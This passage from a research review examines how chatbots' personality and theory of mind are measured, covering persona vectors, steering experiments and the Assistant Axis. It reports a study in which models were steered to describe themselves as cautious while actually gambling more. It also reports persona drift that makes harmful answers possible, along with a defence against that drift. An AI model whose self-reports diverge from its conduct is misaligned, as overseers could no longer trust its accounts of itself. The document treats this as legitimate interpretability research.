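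Responsiveness covers adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging with the request, which is much of what makes a good assistant. Models' self-descriptions of this factor correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who used only model judges would conclude that the questionnaire predicted responsiveness. One possible reason for the gap is that similar training gave the judges and the models they rate similar ideas of a good answer.

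The correlation between self-descriptions and judges' ratings was 0.67 after Contreras adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these don't explain the match. The evidence for a shared bias is still tentative, because the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 only just reached significance (p = 0.042) in one of several possible comparisons. If the bias is real, using three judges instead of one won't remove it, and researchers can't detect it by checking whether the judges agree.

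Human experts can check the judge's decisions. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts review some of them, and a majority of the experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time, and that the judge's agreement with the experts was two thirds of the way from that level to perfect. Such a check is more convincing for a concrete behaviour than for a broad quality like responsiveness, on which people also disagree more.

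Another option is to use a base model as the judge, because it has not had the assistant training that may give chatbots similar preferences. It would still have any biases from its training text, and base models whose training text contains no examples of assistant behaviour are hard to find.

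## Whether the scores reveal mental states

Test answers alone don't show whether a chatbot that says "the basket" is keeping track of what Sally believes, or whether one that calls itself agreeable has an agreeable character. People who argue about this often use evidence for one claim to support another, so it helps to separate four claims.

| Claim | What it would mean | Evidence that bears on it |
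|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives the right answers | It says that Sally will look in the basket | Test scores, especially on altered stories |
| It holds representations that cause the answers | Something in its activations stands for Sally's outdated belief, and changing it changes the answer | Probes, patching and steering |
| It has beliefs or traits | It believes that Sally is mistaken, or it is agreeable | All of the above, how well its answers and actions fit together, and an account of what a belief or trait is |
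| It is conscious | Being the chatbot feels like something | A theory of which systems are conscious |

A chatbot could answer the test questions from a memorised list without having internal states that represent what the questions are about. Even having such states may not amount to having beliefs. A thermostat has an internal state that represents the temperature and switches the heating on, but few people would say it believes the room is cold.

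Experiments on false-belief stories give evidence for the second claim, because altering the output of certain attention heads changes a model's answer. Researchers have looked for personality inside models in much the same way.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work with the AI company Anthropic, introduced persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, and the method finds it from a plain description of the trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied the method to both ends of each Big Five trait. For "outgoing", it works like this:

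1. A separate language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, one encouraging outgoing answers and the other discouraging them. It also writes 40 questions that invite the trait to show, half for building the vector and half for testing it.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A judge model scores the answers, and researchers keep only those that score at least 50 out of 100 for showing the intended trait and for making sense, according to *Persona Matters* (2026).
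3. The researchers average the model's activations over the outgoing answers, do the same for the opposite answers, and subtract the second average from the first.

As a formula, the vector is

v = mean(h, outgoing answers) − mean(h, opposite answers)

where h is the list of activations at one layer. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If the averages were (4, 1) and (1, 2), the vector would be (3, −1). Averaging over many questions cancels out most of what the answers were about and leaves what differs between the two ways of answering.

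To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes, so h becomes h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. To monitor the model, they measure how far the activations already point along v, without changing them. In the example, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 11 for the average outgoing answer and 1 for the average opposite one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on how developers train chatbots, notes that further training sometimes changes a model's character by accident, and that subtracting a vector could suppress the unwanted trait without retraining.

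Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed each trait. The table gives six of their ten directions.

| Direction | α = 0 (unsteered) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

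The unsteered scores resemble chatbots' usual questionnaire profile of high dependability, high calm and middling extraversion. The steered scores show that activations along these directions affect what the model writes, which a questionnaire cannot establish. The profile also changes easily. One addition to the model's activations makes it write carelessly or nervously, though it hardly becomes self-interested. Feng and colleagues attribute that resistance to safety training.

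It is less clear that models represent the Big Five as five separate traits. Feng and colleagues call their directions approximately independent, but the ones for "nervous" and "careless" partly overlap. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites another study that found that the Big Five directions depend on one another.

### Defaults and hidden traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used persona vectors to map 53 traits, including the Big Five, in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10, and intractable if it started low and stayed low.

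Helpful working habits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of 17 therapist traits to be desirable. These seven included all six of the traits that were natural in both models, such as empathy. This fits the idea that training makes approved behaviour the default.

The two models differed more in general personality and style. In this group, Qwen had three natural traits and 16 steerable ones, while gpt-oss had seven natural traits, seven steerable ones and four that resisted steering. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because gpt-oss graded the answers, including its own. If the difference is real, a questionnaire would miss it, since two models with the same default answers could differ in how easily they can be steered away from those answers.

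Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, built their directions from questionnaire scores instead of opposed prompts. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. They recorded the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions in character, and fitted a direction for each trait to predict the characters' scores from those activations. The directions also separated adjectives for the high end of each trait from adjectives for the low end, so they captured more than the wording of the questionnaire.

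The directions gave only weak control over the model. Pushing along the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose from a list to describe itself, but it had no visible effect on those choices when the prompt described a character. It also had little visible effect on open-ended answers, though Frising and Balcells judged these by reading them and could have missed small changes. Even so, a direction that predicts questionnaire scores well does not necessarily control how a model writes.

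### Separate directions for self-report and conduct

Chatbots' questionnaire answers mostly failed to predict their behavior, but this could be because the questionnaire and the task put the model in different internal states. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, removed this difference by adding the same direction to the model's activations during both. If a single risk-taking trait underlay the self-description and the behavior, changing that trait should have changed both.

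They tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The models played the card game from the group's earlier work and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. They also filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about risky activities. The table shows the typical effect of directions from four sources. One unit is the standard deviation of the effects of random directions, and the researchers treated anything up to 3.5 as no clear effect.

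| Source of the direction | Effect on conduct | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |

Directions built from descriptions, including one made with Chen's persona-vector recipe, made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't make them take risks. Directions built from the models' own choices made them take risks but didn't make them describe themselves as risk-takers. Instructions changed both self-descriptions and behavior, but mainly through cues such as words for large quantities. After the researchers removed such cues, only 32 percent of the effect on behavior remained.

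Kocielnik's group then combined one direction that changed behavior with one that changed self-report. Behavior and self-report usually shifted together, but reversing the sign of the self-report direction made them shift opposite ways in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. A model could then describe itself as more cautious while gambling more, or as less cautious while gambling less.

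This is strong evidence that self-described and actual risk-taking have largely separate causes in these models. Feng and colleagues' finding that persona vectors changed what a model wrote can be consistent with this, because their judge scored how strongly a text displayed a trait. A persona vector may capture how to portray a nervous or outgoing character in words, a real ability that affects users, without changing the decisions that psychologists would expect the trait to influence.

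The directions built from choices don't seem to represent a general trait either, because they kept only 7 percent of their effect when the researchers moved them from one game to the other. People's willingness to take risks also varies between areas of life, although part of it is general. The experiment covered one trait, single decisions and fairly small models, so larger models or other traits could be better connected.

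### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector describes one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked where a chatbot's whole default character lies among all the characters it can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role over the rest. They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants.

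The default assistant's activations lay almost at the consultant end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1. On the next nine directions, they were somewhere in the middle. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the assistant's average activations minus the average of all the roles the model fully played. The direction they had found from the roles alone pointed much the same way, which is better evidence because the new definition automatically puts the assistant at one end.

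Pushing a model along the axis changed the identity it gave. Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it when it was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from. When pushed away from the assistant end, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo, and in the role of a debugger it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose when pushed harder.

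The axis seems to exist before assistant training. Lu and colleagues took it from instruction-tuned models and applied it to base models. The base models then more often completed "My job is to" with supportive professions such as therapist, and more often described themselves with words like "friendly" and "kind". Training apparently builds the assistant partly from helpful human characters the model had already learned from text.

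A model can still move away from the assistant persona during a conversation. The researchers had other chatbots play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when a user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Drift made harmful answers possible but not inevitable. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

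To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum value along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activations' current position along it, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 to reach 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

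These results support the second claim for character as a whole, because something in the activations corresponds to the default persona, and changing it changes how the model behaves. They also show that this persona is one of many the same model can adopt, which matters for deciding what a personality score describes.

### The same answers or the same computation

The argument over theory of mind began with a choice Kosinski offered after GPT-4 solved most of his tasks. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats Ullman's summary of it: either the tests are valid and the models that pass have a theory of mind, or the models have none and psychologists must rethink the tests and perhaps drop them. The appeal of this argument is its fairness, since refusing to count a pass as evidence for a machine looks like prejudice if it counts for a child.

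Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, reply with the mirror test. A child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror and touches its own forehead, which suggests that it recognises itself. A robot programmed only to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot would also pass, without recognising itself, but that is no reason to stop using the test on children. Kosinski's choice leaves out the possibility that a test is valid for one kind of test-taker and not for another.

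The robot example shows that passing a test doesn't prove a system has mental states, but it doesn't show that language models work like the robot. Kosinski's controls and the experiments on attention heads are both evidence against the models using such a simple mechanism.

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute arises because "having a theory of mind" can mean either giving the same answers as people or reaching them by the same computation. Researchers who credit models with the ability mostly compare answers, while sceptics alter the stories to show that the computation differs, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues prefer to study the computation, because nobody can test every situation in which people think about minds. They return to Ullman's comparison with a memorised multiplication table.

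Their analogy also suggests a problem with requiring a chatbot to use the same computation as people. A pocket calculator works in binary and doesn't follow the method children learn at school, but it does multiply, because its procedure works for any numbers that fit. The table lacks that generality. Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o for such generality and found that it fell short. Psychologists also disagree about how people understand each other's mental states. People may apply a theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read some mental states directly from what they see, so there is no agreed standard for a chatbot to match.

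Altered stories also have a weakness as a test of computation, because a model may fail them for lack of common sense. Hu and colleagues add that people also did worse on altered stories in one experiment, although models did much worse than people.

### Simpler explanations first

Pang and colleagues answered Kosinski with Morgan's Canon, a rule from the study of animals that researchers should not explain behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one will do. They concede that the rule may lack justification, but think that ignoring simple associations is also a mistake. People who have a theory of mind wrote the training text and rated the answers, so a model could reproduce the results of their thinking by recognising patterns. Pang and colleagues therefore want a range of converging evidence before anyone credits models with a theory of mind, though they don't rule it out.

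A model trained specifically on false-belief tasks should find false beliefs even where there are none, for instance when the container in the story is transparent. Models made this error on the altered stories, and reasoning models still make it on some of them. The errors don't prove special training, however, because a model could learn the usual plot from ordinary text.

Pang and colleagues also ask for tasks whose patterns differ radically from the published ones. The comparison of beliefs, photographs and Python lists comes close to this by examining a model's internal workings. The demand for converging evidence is reasonable. Researchers have found such evidence for some of the steps involved in following simple stories, but not for a general theory-of-mind ability.

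Some people argue, without looking at such evidence, that a system trained only to predict the next word can't be doing anything as complex as thinking. Keller and Eisenmann object that a simple goal can produce complex means of reaching it. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Keller and Eisenmann also reject the idea that a mental ability must be either fully human or absent, since people have abilities to different degrees.

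One group of researchers gave GPT-4o a classic test of cognitive dissonance, people's tendency to bring their opinions into line with what they have done, and saw signs of something like a human self in the results. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reply in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that the text already in the conversation can explain any effect in a language model. This is true, but it doesn't rule out a mental explanation by itself, because activity in neurons likewise explains everything that people do. Their reply is still useful as a warning that a human-like result needs an explanation that fits the model, which may have nothing to do with why people show the same effect.

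### When a representation is a belief

Even if a model represents Sally's outdated belief and uses it to answer, whether the model believes that Sally is mistaken depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have long disagreed about that.

On one view, believing something means being disposed to act and speak as if it were true. Daniel Dennett defended the related view that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On the rival view, associated with Jerry Fodor, a belief is an internal representation that plays the right part in causing thought and action. Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar split over whether machines understand. Ability-based accounts require only good performance, while model-based accounts also require suitable internal representations.

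On the dispositional view, a chatbot must do more than answer the test questions correctly to count as having beliefs. Someone who believes that Mary doesn't know about the mouldy chips will also expect her to pay and won't blame her. GPT-4o recognised that such characters were unaware but usually blamed them anyway, so it had only some of the dispositions that go with the belief. On this view, it is natural to conclude that GPT-4o partly believed they were unaware, or believed it only when someone asked directly. There is a better case for GPT-5, which succeeded at producing beliefs in others as well as answering questions about them, but it still judged the characters' conduct wrongly more often than not.

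One objection to the dispositional view is that a large enough table of stored replies would also behave as if it had beliefs. Requiring the right internal representations excludes the table. Steering experiments provide some evidence of such representations, but so far they show only that a state in a small open model affects the answer to one type of question. A belief should also be available for explaining, blaming, advising and planning, and researchers have not yet traced a single state through all of these uses.

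On either view, the evidence for belief-like states is better than a test score alone could provide, and it comes in degrees. A yes-or-no answer would not distinguish a model that only names the right basket from one that also acts on what Sally thinks.

### Traits that belong to a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, describes a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, words like "believes" and "agreeable" apply to the character, as they would to a character in a novel.

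The paper goes further and suggests that a chatbot keeps a set of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to one character. Something similar can happen in the game of twenty questions, where a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot in that role need not have picked an object. It produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, and every answer narrows the set of possible objects. If the software generated the final reveal twice, it could name two different objects.

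This explains several questionnaire results well. If the character's talkativeness was not fixed before the question came, the order of the questions and the visible earlier answers could determine it. The drift that Lu and colleagues measured also fits this explanation, because each user message changes which characters are likely.

But training has already greatly narrowed the set of characters a model might play before the user writes anything. Unsteered models almost always write calmly and dependably, and the default assistant has a recognisable position in the activations. We would not expect this if every character were equally likely at the start. The role-play view works better if the model starts with one strongly preferred character but can switch to others.

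A personality trait matters even if it belongs only to a character the model plays, because users interact only with that character and are affected by its patience or flattery. The distinction between character and model is weaker for theory of mind. An actor can play a kind man without being kind, but can't win a chess game on stage against a real opponent without being able to play chess. Similarly, a model can't play a character who reliably works out what other people believe unless the model can work it out.

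### Six marks of personality

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) ask whether chatbots have personality as psychologists define it. They take six criteria for a personality trait from the psychological literature, review the studies on each, and conclude that chatbots fully meet none of them. Some of these criteria are fairer than others.

It is fair to require that a trait be internal, because a trait is supposed to explain behaviour and not merely restate it. Zierahn and colleagues find mixed evidence that chatbots have such traits, but most of what they review is questionnaire answers. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are more direct evidence that something internal shapes a chatbot's style. The experiments on risk-taking are evidence against an internal trait, because self-description and conduct depended on different directions in the model's activations.

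**It is stable over time.** Psychologists require this of a personality trait because people age and have experiences that could change them. A released model's parameters don't change until the developer replaces them, so a trait would be stable within one version by default but may change with the next update. The requirement makes sense only for a product that keeps its name through several versions, and the few studies of such products have produced conflicting results.

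**A personality is consistent across situations.** Zierahn and colleagues object that chatbots take on whatever personality a prompt assigns. This seems too strict, since people told to answer as someone else would also change their answers. But chatbots' answers also change with paraphrasing, the language used and the mood of the conversation. That is a fair objection, because nobody asked the chatbot to be different.

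One requirement is that a test distinguishes individuals. Zierahn and colleagues find that chatbots share one socially desirable profile, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rank them. The requirement is fair for a test meant to measure differences, but chatbots can share a trait, so a chatbot doesn't have to differ from others to have a character.

**It influences behaviour.** This is the hardest of the six to give up, because something that affects only questionnaire answers shouldn't be called a trait. But chatbots should be held to the same standard as people, whose Big Five scores predict single acts only weakly. Chatbots' Big Five self-reports mostly predict their behaviour even less well, though answers to more specific questions sometimes predict it better.

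Zierahn and colleagues doubt that the Big Five suit chatbots, since the questionnaires ask about things like leaving belongings around, and a chatbot has no belongings. This is a good argument against the questionnaires, but chatbots may still have other traits. Zierahn and colleagues suggest looking for ones that suit them, such as how strictly a model follows instructions.

The conclusion that the questionnaires don't measure the equivalent of human personality is well supported, mainly by the chatbots' failures on consistency and behaviour. The summary "None fully met" makes all the failures look equally important, but a chatbot could fail on individual differences or on the wording of the items and still have a character of some kind.

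### What chatbots say about their inner lives

Asking a chatbot directly about its feelings yields only weak evidence, because it would probably say it had them whether or not it did. Its training text is full of people describing what they feel, so it can produce similar descriptions without feeling anything. Denials are also weak evidence, because developers can train a model to say that it has no emotions even if it has some.

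In the Assistant Axis experiments, researchers added a direction to Qwen's activations, and the model falsely claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Questions about inner life can have a similar effect in ordinary use. Demands to describe experience, such as one asking what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out", were among the messages that moved models furthest from their default persona. A user who presses a chatbot to drop its trained manner and speak honestly may therefore get a different character, with no better access to the facts.

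Self-reports still carry some information when researchers can check them. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on risky choices accurately described themselves as risk-seeking. They nevertheless call self-report a weak and easily manipulated signal of behaviour, since they could make models report caution while acting riskily. Researchers can compare a report about risk-taking with what the model does, but they have no comparable check for a report of consciousness, because theories disagree about which systems are conscious and what signs would show it.

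Passing these tests is weak evidence that a chatbot is conscious. Two-year-olds fail the Sally-Anne test and can't fill in a questionnaire, but hardly anyone doubts that they feel things, so the results are a poor guide to consciousness even in children.
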